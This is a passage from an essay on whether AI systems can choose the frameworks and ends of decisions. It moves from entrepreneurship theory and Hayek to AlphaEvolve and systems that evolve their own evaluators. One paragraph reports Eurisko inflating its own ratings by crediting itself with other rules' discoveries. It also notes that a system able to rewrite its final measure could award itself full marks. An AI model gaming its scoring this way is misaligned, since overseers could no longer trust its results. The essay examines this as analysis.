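Klein applies this to current AI in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026). He distinguishes derived judgment, which people exercise within goals and limits that others have set, from original judgment, which means setting the goals and accepting responsibility for the results. In his view, AI excels at derived judgment but cannot "originate the ends toward which those calculations are directed".

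He expects AI to widen the range of alternatives that managers consider, find hidden patterns and test assumptions, so he concedes to it a good part of setting the options and the model of the world. He reserves the choice of ends and the responsibility for people. He bases the claim about ends on Ludwig von Mises, who defined human action as purposeful behaviour aimed at chosen ends. But if only a human agent counts as choosing an end, nothing a machine did could ever be evidence against the claim. The distinction between derived and original judgment also doesn't separate machines from people, since most employees exercise derived judgment all day and nobody infers that they can't set a goal. As for responsibility, a machine can't go bankrupt or stand trial, but only because the law doesn't provide for it.

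In *Are the Futures Computable?*, which first appeared in December 2023, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) try to trace the limit to computation itself. They divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems: actor ignorance (entrepreneurs lack knowledge that matters), practical indeterminism (nobody can work out in practice how events will unfold), agentic novelty (people do new things) and competitive recursion (rivals respond to each other's moves, and then to the responses). They conclude that parts of these problems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find the result faster than by letting the process run.

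They have in mind cases like competitive recursion, in which two firms each use a machine to predict the other. Each forecast depends on the other, and a better machine at one firm makes the other firm's problem harder. More computing power for everyone needn't make the future easier to predict. But unless human thought is something other than computation, people can't shortcut a process that machines can't, so irreducibility limits everyone's forecasts without giving people an advantage.

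Gans, one of the economists behind the prediction view, has tackled the missing probabilities. Gans (2025), in *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, uses a model by Truman Bewley in which the decision-maker has a whole set $P$ of probability distributions and no way to choose among them. One action $x$ beats another, $y$, only if it scores higher under every distribution in the set:

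$$\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,u(x,\theta) \;>\; \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,u(y,\theta) \quad \text{for all } p \in P$$

Suppose that launching a product gains 30 if there is a market for it and loses 10 if there isn't, and the founder can only put the chance of a market between 10% and 60%. The expected value of launching is then between −6 and 14, against 0 for doing nothing, so the model doesn't rank the two. The founder then runs a trial sale, and it succeeds. If success was four times as likely with a market as without one, the chance of a market is now between 31% and 86%, and the expected value of launching is at least 2. Gans finds that the main results of the standard theory about experiments, venture finance and strategy still hold in this setting.

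So a calculation can be done without reliable probabilities, but it still requires the two states, "market" and "no market", and somebody has to think of them. Gans answers the milder form of Knightian uncertainty but leaves the harder form, where the list of possible states is missing, largely unresolved.

The best reply to the harder form accepts that nobody can list the outcomes and that entrepreneurs act anyway. They use analogy, hunches and small trials rather than calculating the best action from a list. But the fourth premise relies on two different senses of "calculate". Every program calculates in the sense that it follows steps, but those steps needn't consist of scoring listed outcomes. When a language model suggests a business idea, it does so without weighing up a list of possible market states, though the suggestion may be poor.

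Natural selection is a more extreme case. It has no foresight, theory or list of futures, yet it has produced animals that thrive in places where their ancestors never lived. Many variants arise and most die out, which is roughly what happens to new firms too. To turn Knight's point into a limit on computation, someone would have to identify what people do when they face a future that isn't on their list, and show that no program can do it. Knight had no reason to try this, because he wrote before electronic computers existed.

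Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) replied directly to Townsend and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. Three of the scholars who wrote that reply later joined a fuller defence of machines. In *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?*, Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues (2026) follow Wittgenstein in treating thought as something people do with language, and Turing in judging intelligence by performance. They infer that mastery of language may be enough to support work that calls for judgment. In one of their two studies, a language model combined experts' rhetorical strategies to write and refine entrepreneurs' pitches. In the other, an experiment, the pitches improved measurably when the model revised them with guidance from the people they were meant to persuade. But a pitch comes after somebody has decided what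 to sell, so the studies are more relevant to persuasion than to the choice of a venture.

Persuasion may matter more here than it seems to. *Entrepreneurship as Agreement Under Uncertainty*, a post about how founders win over investors, suggests defining Knightian uncertainty as a group's inability to agree on what might happen and how likely it is. On that definition, a machine that helped a founder and an investor picture the same future would reduce the uncertainty without predicting anything. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, also expect AI to help people set agendas and formulate problems. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) goes further and holds that events are already falsifying the claim that AI lacks entrepreneurial judgment.

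### Whether a computer could plan an economy

Economists had argued about computers and given data long before this. In 1920 Mises claimed that socialist planners could not allocate resources sensibly, because without private ownership of factories and machines, these would have no real market prices. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lowering it whenever demand fell short. This exchange became known as the socialist calculation debate.

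In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that planners and much of economic theory had misunderstood the economic problem. If we have all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means, he wrote, the problem that remains "is purely one of logic". That problem is optimisation within a framework. But no single mind ever has all that information for a whole society. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. People also have ends whose relative importance only they know. Much of this knowledge never gets into statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality.

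In Hayek's account, prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Lange returned to the dispute in 1967. He said that if he were writing his old essay again, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, slow and prone to swings. This fits his general view of the subject. Kowalik (2018) recounts that the outline of a textbook Lange began in 1945 had a chapter on the ideal allocation of resources but none on socialism.

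Hayek and Robbins had earlier objected that there were too many equations to solve. A faster computer answers that objection, but not Hayek's 1945 objection about where the numbers in the equations come from. Lange also conceded that present prices reflect present conditions, which investment changes. For example, nobody wants a television set until there is a television industry. For long-term development, planners would therefore have to supply the framework before the computer could start, by setting an objective, such as the largest increase in national income over some period, and stating the constraints.

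Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. The obstacle he saw was getting hold of the information, not computing the solution, and opinions differ on whether AI removes it. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek's argument to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with knowledge that by its nature cannot enter into statistics. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is turning a growing share of that knowledge into data. For example, sales records at Walmart's headquarters can now reveal surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which once only the local shopkeeper would have known about.

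They model a headquarters with two local managers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could realise alone, and let $\lambda$ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies that value. As long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, it is best for them to own their shops, because they then work harder at learning what the neighbourhood wants. Once the knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to do better whenever

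$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to raise the return on effort by more than 60%. With $N$ managers and a headquarters that can process information about only $K$ of them, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten managers and $\alpha$ still at a fifth, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of five of them and about 1.2 if it can keep track of all ten. AI lowers the threshold by raising $K$.

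Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical cases show that such shifts can happen even with modest technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system from headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that the managers' job was to carry out the plan, not to plan. But headquarters had chosen the system's aims, so the case is more about where decisions are made than about the choice of ends. Their model of the future assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do, so it can't be evidence that such AI will exist. They also list reasons why local decisions might survive: rare situations with little data, unusual tastes, and the new contingencies that machines create for one another.

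The part of Hayek's argument that survives is Goldfarb's point that machines must learn from people what people want, plus the observation that this knowledge is spread across a great many people. This is narrower than the claim that no machine can choose a framework, and easier to defend.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

Felin and Holweg object to putting prediction at the centre of decision-making at all, and name Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb among those who do. The argument of Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, published in December 2024, comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

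1. New knowledge begins with a belief that existing evidence does not support. The belief leads someone to a causal theory, and the theory leads to experiments that produce new evidence.
2. A system trained to predict from past data gives a claim only as much weight as those data give it.
3. So such a system cannot begin the process, except by a fluke.

They call the mismatch in the first premise a *data-belief asymmetry*. They illustrate the second premise by comparing how machines and children learn language. By their figures, a language model of early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion tokens (roughly, words), while a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, around 350,000 times fewer. Yet the child still comes to say things that don't closely resemble anything it has heard, while the model, in their view, mostly rephrases what its training texts already contain.

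Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo. Most of the astronomy it learned from, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the popular textbooks, would put the Earth at the centre, with tables that predict the planets' positions remarkably well. Copernicus would appear, if at all, as a fringe author. If asked about Galileo, the model would call his view a delusion, and it would treat the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a famous astronomer, more favourably. They argue that the model cannot find out which of two unsupported beliefs will turn out to be true, because its only evidence is how often people have written things.

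This is persuasive about a system that can only read. But a scholar who could only read would probably have sided with Ptolemy as well, as most scholars did. Galileo had a telescope. The comparison gives one side an instrument and the other a library, so it can't tell us whether the difference lies in the mind or in the equipment. Frequency is also too simple an account of what a language model does, since the model continues whatever text it receives, and a page of Copernican argument would tend to draw out more of the same. (Researchers have since trained models on nothing but old texts, so this no longer has to remain a thought experiment.)

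The other case is powered flight, for which the evidence looked bad around 1900. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no bird above 50 pounds can fly, Lord Kelvin said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash in 1896. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

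The brothers asked why earlier machines had failed, and split flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, measured how wings of different shapes performed at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. LeConte had looked at what birds weigh, whereas the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn, which helped them work out how to control roll by twisting the aircraft's wings. They also chose their test site from a list of requirements: steady wind, open space, soft sand and privacy.

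Felin and Holweg admit that they picked this example with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance a delusion from an idea ahead of its time. They also measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act on it, but people also act on ideas they think unlikely to work when the payoff is large enough. Suppose the evidence of 1900 justified only a 2% chance that a series of tests would lead to flight, and that the tests cost 10 while flight was worth 1,000. The tests would then have an expected value of 20, twice their cost, so somebody who believed exactly what the evidence supported would have built the wind tunnel too.

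The calculation leaves out where the tests came from. "Treat steering as a separate problem from lift" has to be among the options before any calculation can favour it. This is a better argument than the one about contrarian belief, but Felin and Holweg make it only in passing, when they describe formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving an unfamiliar one.

They say that people show this ability and AI does not. That described the systems of the time, and they offer no proof that it must stay true. In a footnote they grant that the reasoning they claim for people "could be mimicked or replicated by future AI systems", yet elsewhere they call the limits of language models structural. Both statements can be true if the limits apply only to systems that just predict text, but then the limits don't apply to systems that run experiments and learn from the results. Their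 flat claim that a language model cannot solve new problems is already wrong, since AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (Hunter, 2024) was an early reply, based on an earlier draft of that paper. Hunter asked the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it answered no. When told to play a creative scientist who develops theories of unexpected phenomena, it speculated that the table might have some rudimentary awareness. This shows that a model can state a belief the evidence doesn't support. However, a person chose the role, and the exchange doesn't show that the model can do the harder task of telling which unorthodox beliefs are worth pursuing.

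Hunter's better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a system that learns which word comes next might also learn which action to take next. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model unable to act on its surroundings cannot learn anything new about them, so their disagreement depends on whether the model can run experiments.

Felin and Holweg have one argument that better machines would not weaken. If all firms consult the same model, they will get similar advice, and a strategy that rivals can predict is worth little. A firm therefore needs something its rivals lack. This could be a theory held by the people who run it, as Felin and Holweg suppose, but private data or a differently trained machine would also work.

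### Coping with systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith aim at computation as such. Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, a philosopher who rejects their conclusion, restates their main argument in four steps:

1. There are complex systems that no computational model can capture accurately enough to be reliable for the purpose at hand.
2. People cope with the world.
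3. If brains are computers, people cope only if their brains have such reliable models of some of these systems.
4. So brains are not computers.

The first premise rests on the claim that the equations for many natural systems cannot be solved exactly in practice, and that small errors grow quickly. Suppose an error doubles at every step. If the first measurement is off by one part in a million, the error is as large as the thing measured after about 20 steps. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about 10 steps, and faster computers hardly help. Yet people mostly cope with weather, crowds and each other. Landgrebe and Smith explain this by *dynamical coupling*, meaning that people are physically bound up with their surroundings and respond to them continuously, without first computing a model.

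Jonathan Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument and questions what "cope" means. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models, people don't cope, because they fail to foresee crashes, storms and each other's behaviour. If it means something less demanding, a computer could cope too, because computation can be useful without an accurate model of the whole system.

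When an error doubles at every step, someone who takes a fresh measurement every five steps, each accurate to one part in a million, never has an error above 32 parts in a million, however long the process runs. A sailor keeps a course in this way without predicting the sea. The standard example of dynamical coupling is the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine with no model of the engine. But a small digital controller can do the same job by measuring the speed and adjusting the valve many times a second, so a system can be coupled to the world and also compute.

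A second argument, from Landgrebe and Smith, is that the brain is itself one of the systems that no model can capture, so nobody can emulate it on a computer, and hence it isn't a computer. Jonathan Simon replies that "emulate" can mean either reproducing one particular brain, moment by moment, or building something that works as brains in general do. The first may well be impossible, but a brain could still be a computer. The unpredictability of any one brain doesn't rule out the second. He calls this the Argument from Synthetic Music, by comparison with a synthesiser, which can play a sonata without matching every vibration of a particular performance.

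Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about brains, their argument would be missing another step. Computation might be able to choose frameworks even if people do it by some other process, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

An older argument, by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, applies more clearly to all computation. For any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, there is a sentence stating in effect that the system cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose hold that people can see that this sentence is true, so people can do something the system can't. Jonathan Simon notes that there are reasons to doubt whether people can do this for every such system. He adds that even if they can, coping with the world might need only computable abilities. Choosing a framework might also need only computable abilities, since thinking of telephone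 visits, for example, didn't require anyone to see that an unprovable sentence was true.

### Relevance and the uses of a screwdriver

Two further problems are more relevant than the argument about brains because they concern what goes into a framework. One is the *frame problem*, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted machines to reason about actions in formal logic. A programmer who tells such a machine that painting a block changes its colour must also tell it that painting doesn't change the block's position, its weight or the colour of any other block. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, this could take nearly 100,000 statements about what each action doesn't change.

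Logicians later found compact ways of stating that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The term "frame problem" now also covers a broader difficulty, the one Felin and Holweg have in mind, of deciding which features of a situation matter to a decision. Checking every fact for relevance would take too long, but ignoring the irrelevant facts without checking them requires already knowing which ones they are. The clinic's planners face this problem when they decide whether to include influenza in the model.

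The frame problem was a serious objection to machines that reason from explicit rules. Systems that learn from examples don't work through a list of facts. A language model weights the parts of a text by what has proved useful in training, and it often picks out what matters. It can go badly wrong in a situation unlike its examples, but so can a person. The frame problem therefore counts against one method of programming. Extending it to all computation would require showing that people judge relevance by a method that no program could follow.

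The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who has worked with Felin, claims, more radically, that new uses of things cannot be listed in advance. His favourite example is a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and someone could tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Such uses have no fixed number and no natural order, so in Kauffman's view no algorithm can list them. If he is right, the set $X$ of available actions can never be listed in full, and nobody can optimise over everything that an economy might do.

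Taken literally, the point about listing is doubtful. A computer can print every string of up to 100 characters, using the alphabet and a space. There are about $10^{143}$ of them, mostly nonsense, but they include every use that fits into a line of English. Neither people nor machines could ever search that list, and Kauffman could fairly add that the value of an entry may depend on things nobody has yet invented, which is also a problem for both. But whoever thought of telephone visits did not go through all the uses of a telephone first, and a machine would also only have to produce one. Since a program could print any use that a person can put into words, any advantage people have that no machine can match must lie in recognising which uses are worth having.

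## The view that choosing a framework is a further search

Recognising which uses of a screwdriver are worthwhile means scoring candidates, as any search does. Some writers conclude that choosing a framework is also a search, carried out one level above the search inside the framework. If they are right, a machine that is bad at choosing frameworks needs a better search or a better way of scoring candidates, rather than a separate faculty.

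### One search on top of another

Let $F$ be a set of frameworks. Each framework $f$ has its own actions $X_f$, its own score $u_f$ and its own probabilities $p_f$ over its own list of states. The inner search finds the best solution inside $f$:

$$x^*(f) = \arg\max_{x \in X_f} \sum_{\theta} p_f(\theta \mid D)\, u_f(x,\theta)$$

The outer search then picks the framework whose solution does best on a wider measure, $J$:

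$$\max_{f \in F} \; J\big(f, x^*(f)\big)$$

In the clinic, if $J$ counts only health gain, "face-to-face visits only" scores 280 and "telephone visits allowed" scores 340, so the outer search selects the framework that allows telephone visits.

The inner score can differ from $J$. A firm that wants long-run profit may pay its sales staff by revenue, because they can't work out how a deal will affect profit in ten years. The staff then treat revenue as an end, although the firm uses it as a means to profit. Much of what looks like choosing ends is choosing means when seen from one level up, which is a large part of the view's appeal.

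Someone who knew $J$ and had unlimited computing power could search every possible action for the one with the highest $J$, and wouldn't need two levels. Frameworks are useful because real searchers are limited, as were the chip designers who restricted themselves to standard components. Strictly speaking, $J$ should therefore score the solution the inner search finds, which may be worse than $x^*(f)$.

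### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of this view. He held that people make nonprogrammed decisions by *heuristic search*, using rules of thumb to pick a few promising moves when there are far too many to check. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he had built a program called the General Problem Solver, which compared the present situation with the goal, found a difference and searched for a step that would reduce it. Simon saw no reason why such programs should be limited to routine decisions. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That date was far too early, but his argument didn't depend on it.

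In his 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, Simon answered the objection that a search needs a goal and a set of moves before it can start. He used the example of an architect designing a house. The client's brief doesn't say exactly what would count as a good house or which structures and materials to consider. The architect starts with a rough plan anyway, and each part of it calls to mind further requirements and options. At any moment the architect is working on a small and fairly clear problem, though the problem keeps changing. Simon concluded that this takes a large memory and a way of noticing what in it is relevant, but no new kind of process.

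This view explains well how options and constraints can enter a problem halfway through, but it explains the objective less well, because the architect's requirements come from professional training and a client who can reject the drawings.

### The verger and the tobacco shop

Kirzner's alertness is harder to explain as a search, because people often have their best ideas while looking for something else. In *Discovery and the Deepself* (1999), the economist Daniel Klein uses an example from a story by Somerset Maugham. A verger, or church caretaker, loses his post because he can't read. He walks down a long street wanting a cigarette, finds no shop that sells them, and realises that he could open one. His search for a cigarette doesn't explain how he got the idea of opening a shop.

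Some economists have tried to explain such cases away. George Stigler treated ignorance as a sensible response to the cost of information. Harold Demsetz called discoveries of this kind luck, like striking oil while drilling for water. Neither account fits another of Kirzner's examples, in which Robinson Crusoe catches fish by hand day after day until it occurs to him to make a net. Crusoe has made no effort to get new information, and no chance event has led him to the idea.

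Klein takes his solution from Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who described the mind as a society of simple agents. One part of the verger's mind, the A-brain, looks for a cigarette. A second part, the B-brain, watches the first and searches for ways to improve what it is doing, including ways to earn a living. The empty street is an ordinary search result for the B-brain, but the A-brain experiences it as a sudden insight. Klein explains that such insights often come late because the A-brain would lose its place and make slips if it stopped for every message, although it misses obvious things if it never stops.

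This applies the two-level formula to one person's mind, but a program can also have two levels, with one process that works on a task and another that reviews the first. Klein did not think the layers refuted Kirzner's point, however, because someone can always ask where the B-brain got its goal.

### Asking for a test

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* concedes less to Kirzner's school. Its title alludes to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. If people stop calling something judgment once a machine can do it, no evidence could count against their claim that machines cannot exercise judgment. The paper begins to develop a test that the claim could fail, and holds that the claim is already failing "by whatever falsifiable standard one wishes to invoke".

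The demand for a test is fair, since some arguments, such as Peter Klein's from Mises's definition of action, include no test. But the verdict is too sweeping, because it depends on which part of judgment the test covers. The paper also ties entrepreneurial judgment to Stigler's theory of search, in which a buyer keeps asking for prices until another quote isn't worth the trouble. But Stigler's buyer, unlike the verger, already knows what to buy. The paper's other link, a resemblance between language models and constrained maximisation, is weak evidence because the same could be said of a program trained to recognise cats.

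In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models and people ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the outcomes. The human rankings' correlations with the outcomes ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and several leading models did better. The models ranked existing projects and did not have to come up with any themselves.

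*Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes new business ideas as no longer scarce now that generative AI can produce them. A machine that can also rank those ideas can carry out both halves of a search for a venture. In the Kickstarter test, however, the researchers chose success in raising money as $J$.

### Theories that went out of fashion

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) applies the same idea to science. It gives every possible scientific framework $f$ a score $C(f)$, which combines what the framework fails to predict, how hard its predictions are to compute and how far it obscures the structure of nature. The best framework has the lowest score. Scientists mostly improve their theories by small steps, so they can get stuck with a framework that no small step improves, even though a better one exists. Textbooks,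 grants, journals and careers then keep them there.

Mabrok's best example is the theory of lift. The standard theory, which goes back to Martin Kutta in 1910, requires a wing with a single sharp trailing edge and fails for wings with several sharp edges or none. Haithem Taha and his group developed a more general theory from a nineteenth-century principle of Heinrich Hertz's, which the pioneers of flight could have used but did not. Mabrok thinks AI could do this systematically by matching abandoned theories with current open problems, because the old ideas are in its training data and it has no career or doctoral training that commits it to one method.

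That is only partly convincing. A language model has no career, but it learned from the writing of people who did, and they wrote little about unfashionable theories. Mabrok takes this objection seriously, and also warns that AI could entrench current theories by making work within them more productive. Another difficulty is that $C$ adds together accuracy, ease of calculation and clarity, so somebody has to decide how to weight them before the search can start.

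### How a program search works

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs, makes it possible to see exactly what a machine searches over and what people give it. One of its problems is the *kissing number*: how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one without overlapping? Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

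1. A person writes an evaluation function, which takes a candidate and returns a score. For the kissing number, it would check that no spheres overlap and count them. The person also supplies a first program, which can be crude, and marks the parts of the code that the system may change.
2. The system draws an earlier program from its database, adds some others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
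3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system makes the change and runs the evaluation function on the new program. It can start with easy tests so that weak candidates drop out early.
5. The system stores promising programs with their scores and returns to the second step.

The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Volker Strassen's 1969 method in this setting. It was also tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known result on about three-quarters and beat it on about a fifth.

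People chose the problem, wrote the objective and decided which code could change. Their evaluation function also contained any model of the world the problem needed. The machine searched for the solution, often in directions its users had not thought of. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the same division in the commercial version, where the user specifies the measures.

Some AI systems nonetheless search for better search methods. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolves search algorithms, which then look for the mathematical object. *EvoX* (2026) goes further and searches for a better strategy for running the evolution, including which earlier programs to build on and what kind of change to ask for. In both cases, the evaluator for the original task stays fixed.

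The people who write the evaluators are searching too. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians seldom knew at the start exactly what to ask for. They ran an experiment, used the results to see what was wrong with their specification, and changed it. An AI assistant drafted the problem statement, the first program and the evaluation function, and a second agent looked for known ways of cheating the score. Posing some problems differently also helped. For kissing numbers in high dimensions, users did better by asking for a search procedure that improved an arrangement of spheres than by asking for the arrangement itself.

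This is good evidence that framework choice can work by trial and error, and that a machine can do much of the drafting. But AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluation function once an experiment was running, and the mathematicians used their own $J$, which they never wrote down, to decide whether a result was interesting enough to pursue.

### Machines that write their own evaluators

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators evolve as well. Their system improves AI agents that write code, research papers or proofs. During each period of the search, a single AI evaluator grades the agents' work while the system develops rival evaluators. At the end of the period, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers had accepted or rejected. If a rival does better, it replaces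 the current evaluator, and the system discards the old evaluator's grades.

Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s true score on the fixed cases. If every measured score is within $\eta$ of the true one, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

So if the measurements are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a change of evaluator can make the grading at most 4 points worse. Regrading old work also stays manageable. If the system doubles the gap between evaluator changes each time, it needs at most 2,000 extra gradings over 1,000 evaluations, compared with about 500,000 if it regraded everything after each evaluation.

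Paper writing has no benchmark of its own, so the evolving evaluators provided the only search signal. A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the resulting writers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The machine wrote the measure that guided the writers, but recorded human decisions determined which measures were kept, so $Q$ served as $J$. The researchers also decided to let the system reward a new evaluator for rejecting papers that the old one accepted, which moves the standard beyond the human record.

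Other systems from 2026 also keep something fixed. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes substitutes that need fewer resources than the full evaluation, and real outcomes determine which ones to keep. *VeriEvolve* (2026) generates evaluators for agents that use software tools, then uses the benchmark's own checker to decide which to admit. The agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) can propose changes to the code that directs its research, but a fixed core accepts or rejects them.

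Designers have good reason not to let a system rewrite its final measure, because it could then get a perfect score by adopting a measure that gives everything full marks. Something similar happened around 1980 with Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb and rate their worth. One rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules credited with discoveries that other rules had made.

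Some systems also choose problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one that extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Scientists had written the papers, so the system was choosing among problems that people had already raised. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), agents propose and pursue their own research directions with no numerical measure to guide them. People set the five broad tasks, but the agents decide what is worth investigating within each. They must therefore rely on standards they already have, mostly from training.

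### Concepts whose value appears later

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, object that searching a space is different from changing the space. Adding "entropy" or "gene" to a language lets people state problems that they couldn't state before. To say when a new concept is worth having, Cao and Yang compare the length of the shortest solutions that a searcher can find without it, $L(t)$ for each task $t$, with their length once it is available, $L'(t)$. If defining the concept $\pi$ takes length $L(\pi)$, the concept pays for itself when

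$$L(\pi) + \sum_t L'(t) < \sum_t L(t)$$

The concept must also make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable. Suppose its definition takes 30 symbols and shortens each solution by 5. The concept saves more symbols than its definition takes over ten tasks, where it saves 50, but not over five, where it saves 25.

Written this way, inventing a concept is itself a search with a score. Cao and Yang acknowledge that a program called DreamCoder already does a limited version of this by turning recurring pieces of code into reusable functions. Their stronger objection is that the tasks that would justify a concept may not exist until people have used it for years, so nobody can calculate the sum when deciding whether to keep the concept. They call this the *verifier gap*.

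This gap explains why machines have advanced fastest where results are easy to check. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that much of biology, medicine and social science has no easy and reliable way to evaluate results. But people also developed the concept of entropy without being able to calculate its future value. Cao and Yang say that science manages despite this because many researchers follow their curiosity and keep apparently useless ideas alive until someone finds a use for them. They suggest that populations of AI agents might do the same. This would be a slow and wasteful form of search.

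### Where the wider measure comes from

The two-level formula leads to the regress of searches, because a search for $J$ would need a measure of its own. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, notes that someone could accuse even sophisticated models of decision-making of "deferring the problem of choice to yet a higher level". Caton's partial answer is to use agents that learn how the world works while they look for the best policy. But such agents maximise a reward, and learning how the world works doesn't determine what that reward should be.

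People are in the same position. Nobody chooses all their own standards, because choosing requires some standards to start with. Klein describes a layered mind in which a C-brain watches the B-brain, and we "never come to a final boss". The economist Roger Garrison concluded that only something like Kirzner's alertness could stop the regress. But naming the stopping point doesn't explain it or show that only people can have one.

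The regress undermines one part of the search view. Wherever the searches stop, the measure used in the highest-level search is not itself the result of a search. Choosing options, constraints, models, problems and intermediate objectives can therefore differ from optimising only in level, but choosing the final $J$ cannot.

If $J$ comes from people, a machine may still choose everything below it, which contradicts the claim that no machine can choose any part of a framework. But Goldfarb's point that machines have to learn from people what people want still stands. People must state what they want, or a machine must infer it from their behaviour. If two board members weigh health against waiting times differently, they have two versions of $J$, and searching through more frameworks won't reconcile them.

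Markets can supply $J$ without anyone writing it down. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms can succeed because they happen to suit their circumstances, even if nobody planned it. Machines could start a thousand ventures, each with a different framework, and let customers decide which survive. To argue this is to concede to Knight's followers that nobody can calculate the winner in advance, and to Hayek that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. But survival is a poor guide to what people value. A firm can prosper by selling things its customers later regret buying, and a public body may face no market. People also make the laws under which firms survive or fail, so some of $J$ still comes from people.

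The remaining possibility is that the machine already has values. A language model can rank two research questions by how interesting they are even if nobody has given it an evaluator. Its preferences come from its training texts and its developers' choices, much as a person's come from evolution and upbringing, so their origin alone doesn't make them unfit to serve as $J$. Of the possible answers, this one least supports the claim that machines cannot choose ends and most supports the claim that people should keep the choice anyway, because a clinic run on such values could pursue aims that neither its board nor its patients had chosen.

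## Whether people should set the ends even if machines could

Even if a machine could rank aims well, and would set the clinic's $w$ (the weight on each patient seen) more wisely than the board, it wouldn't follow that the machine should set it. That depends partly on ability, but also on whose clinic it is, who is bound by its rules and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

### Hume and Kant on ends

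In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A thirsty person can work out by reason that the glass contains poison, but reason can't supply the wish to stay alive. Hume even held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. The expected-score formula has the same structure, because the scores come from outside the formula and the calculation only finds which option does best by them.

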